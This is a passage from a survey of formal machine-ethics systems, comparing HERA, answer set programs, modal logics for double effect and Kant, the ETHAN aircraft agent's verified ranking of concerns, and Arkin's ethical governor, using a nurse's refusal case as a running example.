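| Benefits must not fall below costs | forbidden | permitted | permitted |
| Act utilitarianism | forbidden | forbidden | permitted |
| Rule utilitarianism | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| Code of conduct against killing | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
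| Kant's formula of the end in itself | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| Double effect | forbidden | permitted | forbidden |

Double effect rules out Alpha because it does more harm than good, and Gamma because the deaths supply the organs. Under act utilitarianism, Gamma is the right choice because only total value matters. The facts, causes and values are the same in every row, so the committee can see where the theories differ.

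Rule utilitarianism permits even Alpha, which kills more people than it cures, because the programmers placed all three treatments under one rule about giving uncertain cures, and their totals add up to +20. A separate rule for treatments that kill more than they cure would have excluded Alpha.

Berreby and colleagues also replace the module of the good with one based on the right to life, while keeping the standards of the right. Every patient whom the treatment does not kill counts as +1, including those it leaves unchanged. The totals become 60 for Alpha, 50 for Beta and 40 for Gamma, so act utilitarianism permits only Alpha, where before it permitted only Gamma. A committee that asked what "the utilitarian" would do could get different answers depending on a module that many people would not think to question.

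### What the exact comparison compares

A table like this compares encodings, and an encoding may be a poor version of the theory it is named after. The rule for Kant's formula forbids any action that affects someone in a way that is not the action's aim. The aim here is to cure, and the program counts patients as affected even if their condition does not change. It would therefore forbid a harmless drug that cured 99 patients and left one unchanged, although nobody would have used that patient as a means. Berreby and colleagues acknowledge that their encoding is only one of many possible translations of these principles.

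The double effect rules also differ from HERA's. Berreby and colleagues do not represent intentions separately and treat using an event as a means as equivalent to intending it, whereas *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* represents both beliefs and intentions explicitly. The Paris programs also define causes differently from HERA. An event causes whatever it sets going, so throwing the man out of the boat would count as causing his death even though he would have drowned anyway. Lindner and colleagues criticise the 2015 version for identifying causes by the form of the rules, without testing what would otherwise have happened. Lindner and colleagues' own test seems more careful for plans that use harm as a means, but the Paris account describes the boat case more naturally.

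The defaults carry the risk described earlier, because each standard permits any action that the program cannot prove impermissible. Berreby and colleagues define the costs-and-benefits standard under one name, but their published double effect rules refer to it by a slightly different name. A solver given the rules as printed would never derive that Alpha fails this standard, so it would permit Alpha under double effect. The published results forbid Alpha, so the program they ran presumably used matching names. But a similar spelling mistake in a hospital's version could make the program permit an action it should forbid.

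### The cost of building the models

The main objection to both systems is that people must build every model by hand. Nallur objects that a human must engineer HERA's causal models in advance and that the agent cannot revise them when circumstances change. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel also list the need to build models by hand as a limitation of their work. Their probabilistic extension partly addresses the agent's inability to revise its models, since the robot can learn what people value from praise and blame, but it cannot yet learn what causes what.

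Berreby and colleagues want to shift moral reasoning from the programmer to the program, but they only partly succeed. Their program works out the consequences of each treatment, but the programmer supplies the weights, the aims, the rights and the grouping of actions under rules. She also has to know which facts matter. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* gives the example of a decision to make a vaccine compulsory, which looks different if a significant part of the population is allergic to it. If nobody enters the allergy, the program will correctly apply every theory in the library to an incomplete description of the situation.

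Later models represent more, so they also require more input. HERA's 2017 models do not record who suffers a consequence. In *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018), Lindner and Bentzen add the people an action affects, though they admit that their method still fails on one of Kant's own cases. The *ACE modular framework for computational ethics* (2021), developed in Paris, extends the approach to multiple actions, simultaneous actions and omissions, which would help to model a nurse who accepts a refusal. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) uses Juno, a re-implementation of HERA within a framework for agent programs.

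The objection matters more for some jobs than others. A robot on a busy ward would encounter new situations faster than anyone could model them, so HERA could guide it only in situations its builders foresaw. An ethics committee that discusses refused treatments every month could reuse one model, change the facts for each patient, and argue about the numbers. The work of modelling would partly benefit the committee, because members would have to state whether they consider the nurse's persuasion to be pressure and, if so, how bad it is. Neither system provides a way to choose between theories when they disagree.

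### Profile of HERA and the Paris answer set programs

- Ethical theory: several theories side by side, with no rule for choosing among them; the coded versions sometimes differ from the theories they are named after. Zhong and colleagues list the 2017 Paris program under six standards and HERA under three, which do not include double effect.
- Domain: none in particular; the modeller supplies the facts, causes and utilities for each case.
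- Role: both judge actions as permissible or impermissible; IMMANUEL also explains its verdicts to people.
- Knowledge representation: true-or-false causal models with intentions and utilities in HERA; logic programs with time, events and defaults in Paris.
- Reasoning: model checking in HERA and answer set solving in Paris, both exact relative to the encoded model; checking whole plans can be very slow in the worst case, and the Paris programs permit whatever they cannot show to be wrong.

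## Double effect and Kantian ethics in highly expressive logics

A HERA model can record that a nurse intends a cure, but it can represent her knowledge that her patient wrongly believes the drug is poison only as a single true-or-false label, whose parts the program cannot use. Some moral standards depend on such states of mind. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the example of two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one of them has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. The doctrine of double effect forbids that car's action and permits the other's, although both cars have the same options and utilities.

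*On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) lists what a logic needs for such standards. It needs operators for obligation and for several states of mind, each with a time attached, because the standards depend on what someone believed and intended when she acted. It needs "every" and "some" to compare an action with its alternatives. It must also represent people's beliefs about themselves as themselves, because an extended version of double effect permits self-sacrifice by letting someone use a harm as a means if she knows that only she herself will suffer it. A woman who knows that the harm will fall on the patient in bed four, but does not realise that she is that patient, does not meet this condition.

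Treating "knows" as an ordinary relation in first-order logic can lead to contradictions. Suppose Moe owns a knife, and a detective knows that the knife's owner is the killer but not that Moe is the killer. First-order logic lets one swap two names for the same person, so it follows that the detective knows Moe is the killer, which contradicts the assumption. Modal operators block such swaps inside what somebody knows or believes.

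### The deontic cognitive event calculus

Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Selmer Bringsjord, at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State, use a quantified modal logic called the deontic cognitive event calculus ("deontic" means concerned with obligation). Its core is the event calculus, which the Paris group also uses. The main operators are:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| K(a, t, φ) | agent a knows at time t that φ |
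| B(a, t, φ) | a believes at t that φ |
| D(a, t, φ) | a desires at t that φ |
| I(a, t, φ) | a intends at t that φ |
| P(a, t, φ) | a perceives at t that φ |
| C(t, φ) | φ is common knowledge at t |
| S(a, b, t, φ) | a tells b at t that φ |
| O(a, t, φ, χ) | if φ holds, a ought at t to see to it that χ |

Operators can contain other operators. For a nurse n and a patient p, B(n, t, B(p, t, poison)) means that the nurse believes that the patient believes the drug is poison. Rules of inference determine what the operators mean. For example, whatever someone knows is true, but what she believes may be false. If someone has an obligation under some condition, and believes that she has it and that the condition holds, then she intends to do what the obligation requires.

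### Double effect in five clauses

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, it is sometimes permissible to cause a serious harm as an unintended side effect of a good result, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that result. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord turn this into conditions on an action α by agent a in situation σ. Γ is everything the program has stored, ⊢ means "proves" and ⊬ means "does not prove".

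1. Γ ⊬ O(a, t, σ, a does not do α): the program cannot prove that α is forbidden.
2. Γ ⊢ net utility of α > γ: the good outweighs the bad by more than a positive threshold γ.
3. Intentions:
   - (a) Γ ⊢ I(a, t, g) for at least one good effect g, and the intended good alone is enough to satisfy clause 2.
   - (b) Γ ⊬ I(a, t, b) for every bad effect b.
4. Γ ⊢ b is not a means to g, for every bad effect b and good effect g.
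5. If α has bad effects, a would rather be in a different situation and not have to do α.

For clause 4, the program deletes every stored statement that mentions anything involved in the bad effect. If the good effect then no longer happens, the bad effect was a means to it.

*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* leaves clause 5 for later work. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic*, supply it in two parts. The agent must desire to be in a different situation and believe that she would not do α in a situation that offered her a harmless, permitted action. To prove "if X were true, Y would be true", the program searches its stored statements for a set that is consistent with X and, together with X, implies Y.

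### Diverting a trolley and stopping it with a person

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord test their clauses on versions of the two trolley cases used for HERA, with two people in danger instead of five. In both cases, saving them kills a third person. Each death has a utility of −1, the threshold γ is 0.5, and the program stores an obligation to save the two people.

| Clause | Diverting | Pushing |
|---|---|---|
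| 1: not forbidden | holds | holds |
| 2: enough net good | holds: one death instead of two | holds: one death instead of two |
| 3a: intends a good effect | holds: to save the two | holds: to save the two |
| 3b: intends no bad effect | holds | holds |
| 4: harm is not a means | holds: without the third person, the trolley still changes track | fails: without the third person, nothing stops the trolley |

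The group's theorem prover, ShadowProver, replaces each modal formula with a symbol that has no internal structure and passes the result to SNARK, an ordinary first-order prover. If SNARK finds no proof, ShadowProver applies the modal rules and tries again. The two models contain 39 and 38 formulas. Simulating what happens with and without the action took 1.7 seconds for diverting and 1.4 for pushing. ShadowProver checked clauses 1, 3a and 3b for both cases in 0.57 seconds. Checking clause 4 took 0.49 seconds for diverting and 0.055 for pushing. Clause 5 took longer, at 0.78 seconds for the desire and about 8.4 for the counterfactual belief, which is too slow for a decision as urgent as the trolley case.

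The verdicts match common moral judgement, but they are weak evidence that the intention operators are needed. The program stores the same obligation in both cases and so derives the same intention. Only clause 4 distinguishes the cases, and it depends on what would happen if a person were absent, not on anyone's state of mind. HERA also distinguishes them, without belief operators. The dog-hating car would be a better test of whether the intention operators are needed.

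### The refusal case

The refusal case needs the nested operators more than the trolley cases do. In the following illustrative encoding, "risks" stands for what the infection may do to the patient. The nurse's knowledge in each variant is:

- A: K(n, t, K(p, t, risks)) and K(n, t, not B(p, t, poison))
- B: K(n, t, B(p, t, poison)) and K(n, t, not poison)

Two duties complete the model:

- O(n, t, K(p, t, risks) and not B(p, t, poison), n does not try again)
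- O(n, t, B(p, t, poison) and not poison, n tries again)

In A, the program can prove that trying again is forbidden, so clause 1 fails. In B, it cannot prove this, and the nurse's duty gives her the intention to try again. Because the encoding states what the patient believes, it also separates a patient who fears poison from one whose relatives are pressing him, which MedEthEx could not do. In *Strength Factors*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) describe a refinement, still work in progress, that grades beliefs from "acceptable" to "certain". This would allow the encoding to represent a nurse who is fairly sure that fear explains the refusal.

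Clause 4 may still give the wrong answer in B. Suppose that trying again upsets the patient. To test whether his distress is a means to his cure, the program deletes every statement that mentions him. It can then no longer derive his cure, so it counts the distress as a means and forbids the nurse to try again. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that their test becomes unintuitive when two effects involve the same object. This is normal in medicine, where the person who suffers the treatment is usually the one it cures. HERA's test avoids the problem by switching off a single fact instead of everything about a person.

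The rules for belief cause another difficulty, because the patient never drops a belief or anything that follows from it. If he believes that the drug is poison and the nurse later convinces him that it is safe, he will believe both that it is poison and that it is not. Every statement follows from that contradiction, so he will believe every statement. A hospital would need rules that let patients change their minds. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord present their rules as an idealisation that suits organisations and strategic actors better than ordinary people.

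### Kant's universal law as a test of purposes

*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) presents a different way to judge an agent's purposes. Under Kant's formula of universal law, people should act only on a maxim that they can at the same time will as a universal law. A maxim has the form "I will do this action for this purpose". Olson's Formula of the Universal Law Logic (FULL) follows a reading by Onora O'Neill and Christine Korsgaard, in which an action is wrong if it would stop achieving its purpose once everyone with that purpose acted the same way.

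In Olson's main example, Karli wants money to travel and considers falsely promising Jan that she will repay a loan. Her maxim is:

For(Karli makes Jan a false promise, Karli has money to travel)

FULL turns this into a law by replacing Karli with "everyone" and Jan with "someone":

For every x, if x wills that x has money to travel, then x makes someone a false promise.

Karli must now will this law together with her own maxim. If a contradiction follows, the maxim is impermissible. The proof uses three background facts:

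- Somebody else also wants money to travel.
- A promise to repay brings in money only if the other person believes it.
- People believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

Under the law, somebody makes a false promise, so nobody believes promises and Karli's promise will not get her the money. But by acting on her maxim, she commits herself to the view that it will.

Olson proves two further maxims impermissible. Murdering a rival to get a job securely fails because, if this maxim were a universal law, someone else who wanted the job would murder Karli. Never helping anyone so as to have more leisure fails because Karli must be alive to will anything and cannot stay alive without help. False promises and murder violate what Kantians call perfect duties, which rule out an action altogether, whereas the duty to help is imperfect and requires only some help at some times.

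These proofs need no stored rule against lying or murder, which is an advance on systems that list forbidden acts. But people still have to supply the maxims and background facts, and the results depend heavily on those facts. For example, the last fact about promising implies that if even one person makes a false promise, nobody believes any promise. An honest promise to repay would then be useless too, so the same reasoning would forbid Karli to borrow honestly. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches and plans to add quantifiers such as "few" and "most". Olson also concedes that the result can depend on how an action is described, since a murder described as "destroying a collection of cells" might be permitted.

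A more basic problem comes from FULL's rule that if φ implies ψ, anyone who wills φ also wills ψ. Olson's proofs apply this rule to implications that hold only because of background facts. In classical logic, a false statement implies every statement. If a patient is ill, "he is well" is false and therefore implies "he is not well", so a nurse who wills that he be well also wills that he not be well. Another rule forbids willing both, so nobody could consistently will a goal she has not yet reached. Modal logics usually avoid this by restricting such rules to implications provable without background facts. That restriction would block Olson's proofs as written, because they use the rule to bring facts about borrowers and job candidates into what Karli wills.

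The variants of the refusal case would also be hard to separate with FULL, because the nurse's maxim in both is to try again in order to cure the patient. Olson leaves circumstances out of maxims so that people cannot tailor a maxim to get the answer they want, so the difference would have to come from the background facts or from describing the action in variant B as "correcting a false belief".

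### Principles that observation can test

Hooker and Kim's principles in quantified modal logic offer a third design. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, apply them to action plans, which state an agent's reasons and the action she takes them to justify. They use three principles:

- Generalisation: the agent can rationally believe that everyone with her reasons could act the same way while her reasons still applied.
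- Utility: she can rationally believe that no other action that satisfies the remaining principles would produce more total utility.
- Autonomy: her plan does not conflict with anyone else's ethical plan, unless that person has given informed consent.

A thief who takes a watch because he wants it and can get away with it violates generalisation, because shops would install better security if everyone did this. Pulling a pedestrian out of the path of a car he has not noticed does not violate his autonomy, because he planned to cross only if no car was coming. In the refusal case, the autonomy principle alone would not forbid the nurse to try again, even in A, because she can ask again and the patient can refuse again.

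This approach uses logic only to derive a test proposition from each principle, and observation to check whether that proposition is true. For example, researchers could ask shop owners how they would respond to widespread theft. The approach addresses one weakness of FULL well, because a survey could correct FULL's claim about when people believe promises.

### What the papers prove, and what to do when a proof is late

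| Work | Soundness and completeness | Decidability |
|---|---|---|
| *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* | proves neither for ShadowProver | acknowledges that its logic is undecidable |
| Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, on counterfactuals | prove several properties of the conditional, but neither of these | call consistency hard to check in general and approximate it with a time limit |
| Govindarajulu and colleagues, on the prover | leave both for future work | prove no result |
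| Olson | proves neither, and leaves a theory of models for future work | proves no result; undecidable because FULL contains first-order logic |
| Kim and colleagues | define no deductive system, so neither applies | does not apply |

Even the results on counterfactuals may not apply to double effect. They depend on the assumption that new information never cancels a conclusion, but *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* uses an event calculus in which new information can cancel one.

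If the prover runs out of time on clause 2, 3a or 4, the action is blocked, because those clauses require a proof. Clauses 1 and 3b require only that the program fail to prove something, so stopping too early can let a forbidden action through, as in the earlier program with three rules. The counterfactual reasoner has a similar weakness, because it treats a set of statements as consistent if it finds no contradiction within the time limit.

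Olson treats whatever FULL cannot prove permissible as impermissible. This default looks safer, but a maxim is permissible only if no contradiction follows from it, and in an undecidable logic no search can establish this in every case. All three of Olson's theorems are prohibitions, and Olson argues only informally that a surgeon may cut a willing patient to save his life. The default can also produce conflicting duties. If the prover runs out of time both on giving a drug and on withholding it for the same purpose, both are impermissible. Both are also obligatory, because in FULL an action is obligatory when omitting it is impermissible.

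If a proof does not finish in time, the system should therefore treat the action as undetermined, neither permitted nor prohibited. A robot that acts alone needs a fallback for such cases, such as stopping or calling for help. Stopping can cause harm, as the trolley cases show, so the robot's builders have to choose the fallback for each setting.

### Whose intentions are they?

One objection to the double effect program is that the modellers stipulate its intentions. They store an obligation to save two people, and a rule converts it into an intention. A critic can say that the program intends nothing, and that the formula I(a, t, φ) doesn't give it an intention, just as the word "brave" in a file wouldn't make it brave. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord would prefer the program to derive the obligation from more basic premises, but point out that researchers also tell human participants to save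 the people on the track.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's better reply concerns systems whose goals affect what they do. A planning program searches for actions that lead to an explicit goal, and a different goal can produce a different plan. Calling the goal an intention therefore describes how the program works, without any claim about consciousness. They do not think one can infer intentions from utilities alone, since most people would value a million dollars but do not intend to win it. They therefore require a system to make its intentions and prohibitions available for checking. They accept that this rules out complete black boxes, because asking such a system about its intentions means trusting its answers.

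Kim and colleagues suggest another reply. In their driving examples, the agent behind an autonomous vehicle is the designer of its software, so the intentions belong to a person who actually has them. This reply works poorly for a machine that learns, because perhaps nobody intended the second car to like killing dogs.

Even a real goal can be hard to describe. Someone who pushes a man in front of a trolley could say that she intended only for his body to stop it, not for him to die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this difficulty, the problem of closeness, among the criticisms of double effect. Clause 3b permits the push under this description, but clause 4, which does not mention intentions, still forbids it. The objection matters less for a program that advises a nurse, because the intentions in question are her own, but the program must then rely on what she reports.

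### Profile of the deontic cognitive event calculus and FULL

- Ethical theory: double effect, which combines duties, consequences and intentions, in the calculus; Kant's formula of universal law in FULL.
- Domain: none in particular; people supply the facts, utilities and obligations for the calculus, and the maxims and background facts for FULL.
- Role: both judge actions; the calculus can also check another system's actions if that system exposes its intentions and prohibitions.
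- Knowledge representation: quantified modal logic, with times, nested beliefs and obligations in the calculus, and actions paired with purposes in FULL.
- Reasoning: ShadowProver for the calculus and proofs written out by hand for FULL; both logics are undecidable, and neither has published proofs of soundness or completeness in the works described here.

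## Ranked principles checked by formal verification: the unmanned aircraft study

The logics for double effect and Kantian ethics can express a great deal, but there is no guarantee that a proof will finish in time. In a 2016 study of an unmanned aircraft, Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher, Marija Slavkovik and Matt Webster limited the moral standard to a ranked list of concerns so that a computer could check before take-off whether the aircraft's program, ETHAN, always follows the list. ETHAN was mentioned earlier as a system whose code differs from the theory its builders name.

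The four researchers had aircraft certification in mind. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, an earlier paper on the same program, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues point out that people trust a human pilot to break the rules of the air if lives depend on it. People cannot trust a program in the same way without evidence, and the paper proposes to provide some by proving how the program chooses.

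### An agent with beliefs, desires and intentions

ETHAN is a belief-desire-intention agent. Its beliefs are the information, possibly incomplete or wrong, that it holds about itself and its surroundings. Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. The terms come from psychology, but here they refer to data structures that another program can inspect.

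A programmer supplies the agent's plans. Each plan has a trigger, a condition on the agent's beliefs, and a series of steps. For example, a new goal of avoiding a collision might trigger a plan that applies only if the agent believes it is in the emergency phase of flight. The steps are to request a route to the right, follow it and wait to see whether the danger passes.

In normal flight the agent does no ethical reasoning. Its builders assume that the ordinary plans are ethical and that earlier verification has shown them to obey the rules of the air. The agent uses the ranking only when no plan fits the situation or the plan it has tried isn't working. It then requests new plans from a separate route planner, which labels each one with the concerns it might violate. The agent selects the least bad plan, and if that fails, it tries the next.

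### From three bad landings to one choice

The general list contains four concerns, from least to most serious: damage to property, damage to the aircraft, harm to animals and harm to people. For each phase of flight, the programmer replaces these with concrete concerns and ranks them, giving higher numbers to more serious violations.

In one emergency, which the researchers developed with advice from a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot, the aircraft is low on fuel and cannot find a safe place to land. The planner offers three plans:

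| Plan | Concerns it might violate, with ranks |
|---|---|
| Field with power lines | critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Field with people | people (5), low-flying rule (2) |
| Empty public road | critical infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |

The agent first compares the most serious violation in each plan. This eliminates landing in the field with people, even though that plan violates only two concerns and landing in the field with power lines violates four. The other two plans tie at rank 4, so the agent moves down the ranks until one plan violates fewer concerns than the other. At rank 3, landing in the field with power lines endangers objects on the ground and landing on the road does not, so the aircraft lands on the road.

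The slides for Dennis's talk *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning* describe the tie-break differently. If the worst concerns that the plans do not share are equally bad, the worse plan is the one that violates more concerns in total. Both versions choose the road, but they can disagree in other cases. Suppose one plan violates a concern of rank 3 and one of rank 2, while another violates a different concern of rank 3 and two of rank 1. The first version prefers the second plan, because it violates nothing at rank 2. The slides' version prefers the first plan, because it violates two concerns instead of three. Anyone reusing the method would have to decide which rule to implement before proving anything about it.

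### Many small violations against one grave one

In another emergency, the brakes fail as the aircraft lines up on the runway. Turning left risks damaging the aircraft (rank 1) and the runway lights (rank 2). Turning right risks damaging the aircraft and hitting a member of staff (rank 3), and continuing straight risks hitting a manned aircraft (rank 4). The agent turns left, and it would still turn left if the planner added ten more concerns of rank 1 or 2 to that plan.

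Such strictness is often what people want. It prevents results like the one in which the small pleasures of a hundred strangers justified leaving a man to his tormentors. But the agent records only whether a plan might violate a concern, not how badly or how probably. It would choose to hit the power lines and black out a hospital over accepting a tiny risk to one person at the far edge of a field. Because it counts concerns rather than victims, it also treats a field with fifty people the same as a field with one.

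The count also depends on how the programmer divides the concerns. Dennis and Fisher note that ETHAN treats collisions with people and collisions with aircraft as separate concerns, although both are matters of safety. If a programmer split "airport hardware" into lights and signs of equal rank, a plan that damaged both would count as worse than before. Dennis and Fisher list severity, uncertainty and the choice of concerns among the unsolved problems in machine ethics.

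### How the checker explores the program

A model checker tries every sequence of events that the model allows, whereas a test flight shows what the agent does in only one. The study's model checker, Agent Java PathFinder, runs the agent's own program and follows each possibility wherever incoming information could differ. If an agent may or may not believe that there is an obstacle, and may or may not believe that there is a clear path, the checker examines all four combinations. It can then verify that the agent always tries to stop when it believes there is an obstacle.

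According to Dennis, the researchers varied the aircraft's situation in three ways:

- They used unnamed plans and tried every combination of violated concerns.
- They fixed the plans and their consequences but varied which plans were available.
- They fixed the plans and consequences but varied whether each plan succeeded.

The earlier paper used the third method for an emergency in which an unknown aircraft approaches head on. The rules of the air require a right turn, but the intruder keeps coming. The planner then offers three options. A left turn breaks the right-turn rule (2). A return to base risks a collision with an aircraft (4). An emergency landing risks the same collision (4), breaks the low-flying rule (2) and endangers objects on the ground (3).

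Dennis and colleagues verified four properties, one for each concern. Under each property, whenever the selected plan violates the concern, every plan the agent has not yet tried violates something at least as serious. The properties held for every order in which the plans might fail.

These four properties do not guarantee that the agent chooses the most ethical plan. Suppose the left turn fails and the agent chooses the emergency landing over the return to base. The ranking forbids this, because the landing adds two violations to the same risk of collision. But all four properties would hold, since the return to base also violates the most serious concern. An agent that never selected any plan would satisfy them too. Dennis and colleagues state that further properties of the same kind can establish that the agent always takes the most ethical option, and a regulator should require them.

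### Two minutes or four days

Checking each of the four properties took 21 to 25 seconds on a desktop computer and covered 54 states, so all four took less than two minutes. Nallur, however, gives a figure of four days for four properties in the 2016 study. If that is right, the most likely reason is the number of combinations. With four concerns, a plan can carry any of 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 sets of labels, so three plans give 16<sup>3</sup> = 4,096 combinations. Six concerns and four plans give about 17 million.

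Four days would be tolerable for an aircraft that flies for years with the same program. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) points out that this checker runs off-line, so it doesn't slow the agent down. The delay matters more if the ranking changes. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* describes a hypothetical system that learns its users' priorities and checks its new ranking against standard scenarios as it learns. If each check took four days, the system could check only a small selection of those scenarios.

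Nallur also objects that the method assumes a single, foreseen context and only one applicable plan. The objection about context is largely fair. The agent can switch rankings between phases of flight, but its designers must know every phase in advance, and the agent can be in only one phase at a time. If two phases overlapped, it might have to compare concerns that no single ranking contains. The objection about plans is mistaken, since the agent's whole task is to choose among several plans.

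### What the proof leaves open

The verification shows that the agent follows its ranking, given its beliefs and the labels on its plans, but not that those beliefs are true. If the cameras miss a walker in the field, the agent will believe the field is empty and land there, even though the proof is correct.

The proof also doesn't show that the planner offers enough plans or labels them properly. In the earlier prototype, the researchers wrote planners by hand for each emergency. Dennis and Slavkovik explain that the 2016 verification replaced the planner with a component that generated plans with random labels. This tests the agent's choices well because it covers labels that no real planner would produce, but it doesn't test whether a real planner would find the safe field ten kilometres away.

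Finally, the ranking itself may be wrong, and an agent could still pass every test of whether it obeys that ranking. One code listing in the earlier paper gives damage to the aircraft rank 4 and a collision with a manned aircraft rank 1, the reverse of the order in the text. Under the paper's rule, an agent with those numbers would drive straight at the manned aircraft when its brakes failed. The reported agent turns left, so the program it ran presumably treated the numbers correctly.

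*Specifying Agent Ethics* therefore recommends a second kind of check, which compares the agent's choices with answers that people have agreed on for particular situations. For the aircraft, the researchers checked that it would land on a public road only if no empty field was available. Dennis and Fisher argue that asking the people affected to approve the rules cannot replace this check. Their example is a smart home that applies the doctrine of double effect, using a re-implementation of HERA. A fire breaks out at night, and people can leave only if the lights are on. Because electricity costs money, the designers gave "lights on" a utility of −1, against +10 for people's safety. Turning on the lights therefore counts as a bad means to a good end, so the doctrine forbids the evacuation.

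Every entry in that model looks harmless, and people could easily have approved it. Checking that the house always evacuates in a fire would expose the problem, but fixing it is harder. The designers could not at first agree on a solution, though Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a later effect of the lights being on, so that it is no longer part of the means.

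### The refusal case under two rankings

Modelling the nurse's choice in ETHAN requires two concerns, respecting autonomy and avoiding harm. ETHAN's concerns cover what an agent allows as well as what it causes, so accepting the refusal violates the second concern in both variants. Trying again violates the first in variant A. Whoever labels the plans must decide whether it also does so in variant B, where fear explains the refusal.

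| Trying again violates autonomy in | More serious concern | Advice in A | Advice in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | autonomy | accept | accept |
| A and B | harm | try again | try again |
| A only | autonomy | accept | try again |
| A only | harm | try again | try again |

Only the third row gives the right advice about both patients. It also supports accepting the refusal of the dying patient who has religious objections. But the label, not the ranking, separates A from B, as the autonomy score did in MedEthEx. A model checker could prove that the program follows any of the four rows.

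MedEthEx's case of a patient with a passing virus raises a different difficulty. The patient refuses treatment because of false rumours, and the untreated virus does him no harm. If trying again to persuade him doesn't violate his autonomy, neither option violates a principle, so the program has no basis for choosing the ethicist's answer, which was to accept his refusal.

*Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) presents a small program that reports such ties and leaves them to a human or an additional rule. It too compares violations from the highest priority down, but designers can mark some rules as strict, and the program then rejects any action that breaks a strict rule if an alternative breaks none. In the paper's illustrative ranking, avoiding serious harm has priority 90 and autonomy 70. If accepting the refusal counts as causing serious harm, this ranking implies that the nurse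 should try again in both variants, which is wrong in A. Drechsler and Plump do not claim that their order is universally right, and a hospital could reverse it by editing a table.

### Wider settings, similar limits

Researchers have since applied verification to other kinds of agent, and Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, had already used the same approach on a robot that simulates the outcomes of its actions. They also calculated the probability that the robot would rescue a person on a five-by-five grid. Dennis and Slavkovik report that the results differed greatly from experimental results, largely because the real robot's surroundings differed from the model, which is evidence that a verified model can be a poor guide to what a machine will achieve.

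In *Formal Verification of Ethical Properties in Multiagent Systems*, Mermet derives formal properties from a rule that ranks conflicting moral rules, then proves that an agent's behaviour has them. Other work deals with the uncertainty that ETHAN ignores. In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) introduce a logic for working out what a trained agent ought to do, where its behaviour conflicts with this, and how to change it to remove the conflict. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation of Risk-Based Ethical Decision Making Models* (2025) represents decisions about risk as Petri nets, which are diagrams of states and transitions with exact mathematical rules. Drechsler and Plump also describe a drone study by Ghosh and Smith that allows for changing contexts and several agents.

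These methods widen the range of settings, but it is less clear that they reduce the computation needed for exhaustive checking. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) suggests a way to avoid some of that computation. An enforcer monitors the ethically relevant part of the system's state during operation and corrects the system when it breaks a rule. The enforcer doesn't have to explore every possible future beforehand, but it adds to the system's work at runtime.

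Newer tools can also produce reassuring results that mean little. In *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026), an automatic solver confirmed that a set of rules about consent and financial data was consistent. It did so by finding a case in which the system collected no data. The researchers therefore tested specific violations, such as consent remaining in force after a patient withdrew it, and the solver showed that the rules excluded each one. They also confirmed that the rules permit data collection when it meets every requirement, a test that an inactive system would fail.

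### Profile of ETHAN

- Ethical theory: prima facie duties by name; in code, a strict ranking of concerns for each context, with the number of violations breaking ties.
- Domain: emergencies of unmanned civilian aircraft, in phases of flight that the designers know in advance.
- Role: selects a plan when ordinary plans run out or fail, and passes it to the aircraft's control system.
- Knowledge representation: logical beliefs, goals and plans, with yes-or-no labels for the concerns each plan might violate.
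- Reasoning: comparison of plans by rank; model checking can prove that the agent follows its ranking, relative to its beliefs and the labels on its plans.

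## Robots that test actions before carrying them out: the ethical governor and the consequence engine

ETHAN compares plans that another program has already labelled with the concerns they might violate, but some robots assess an action themselves just before they carry it out. An ethical governor checks the proposed action against stored rules, and a consequence engine simulates what would happen if the robot took it.

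### Arkin's governor for military robots

Ronald Arkin's group named its ethical governor after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The ethical governor sits between the program that proposes actions and the machinery that carries them out, and it checks only actions that use lethal force.

The ethical governor first turns sensor data, maps and mission orders into simple statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark". It then checks these statements against prohibitions, which come mostly from the laws of war (for example, the ban on attacking hospitals), and obligations, which come from the mission's rules of engagement. The governor lets an attack proceed only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation requires it. Otherwise, it blocks the attack and reports to the planner which constraint was the reason.

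In one simulated mission, an unmanned aircraft finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a zone where its orders permit attacks. The aircraft's controller proposes an attack, but the governor blocks it because a cemetery counts as protected cultural property.

The governor is mostly cautious by default because it allows an attack only if there is an obligation to carry it out. But if the cemetery is missing from the map, the governor detects no violation, just as the hospital program detected none when the doctor's explanation was missing from the record.

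The constraints also depend on two difficult judgements. One is discrimination, which means telling legitimate targets from civilians and other protected people. The governor requires a minimum confidence that a target is legitimate, but it relies on the robot's perception system to classify the target. Arkin's group acknowledged that this was a major assumption, and Dennis and Fisher point out that the case studies supplied the necessary information in advance.

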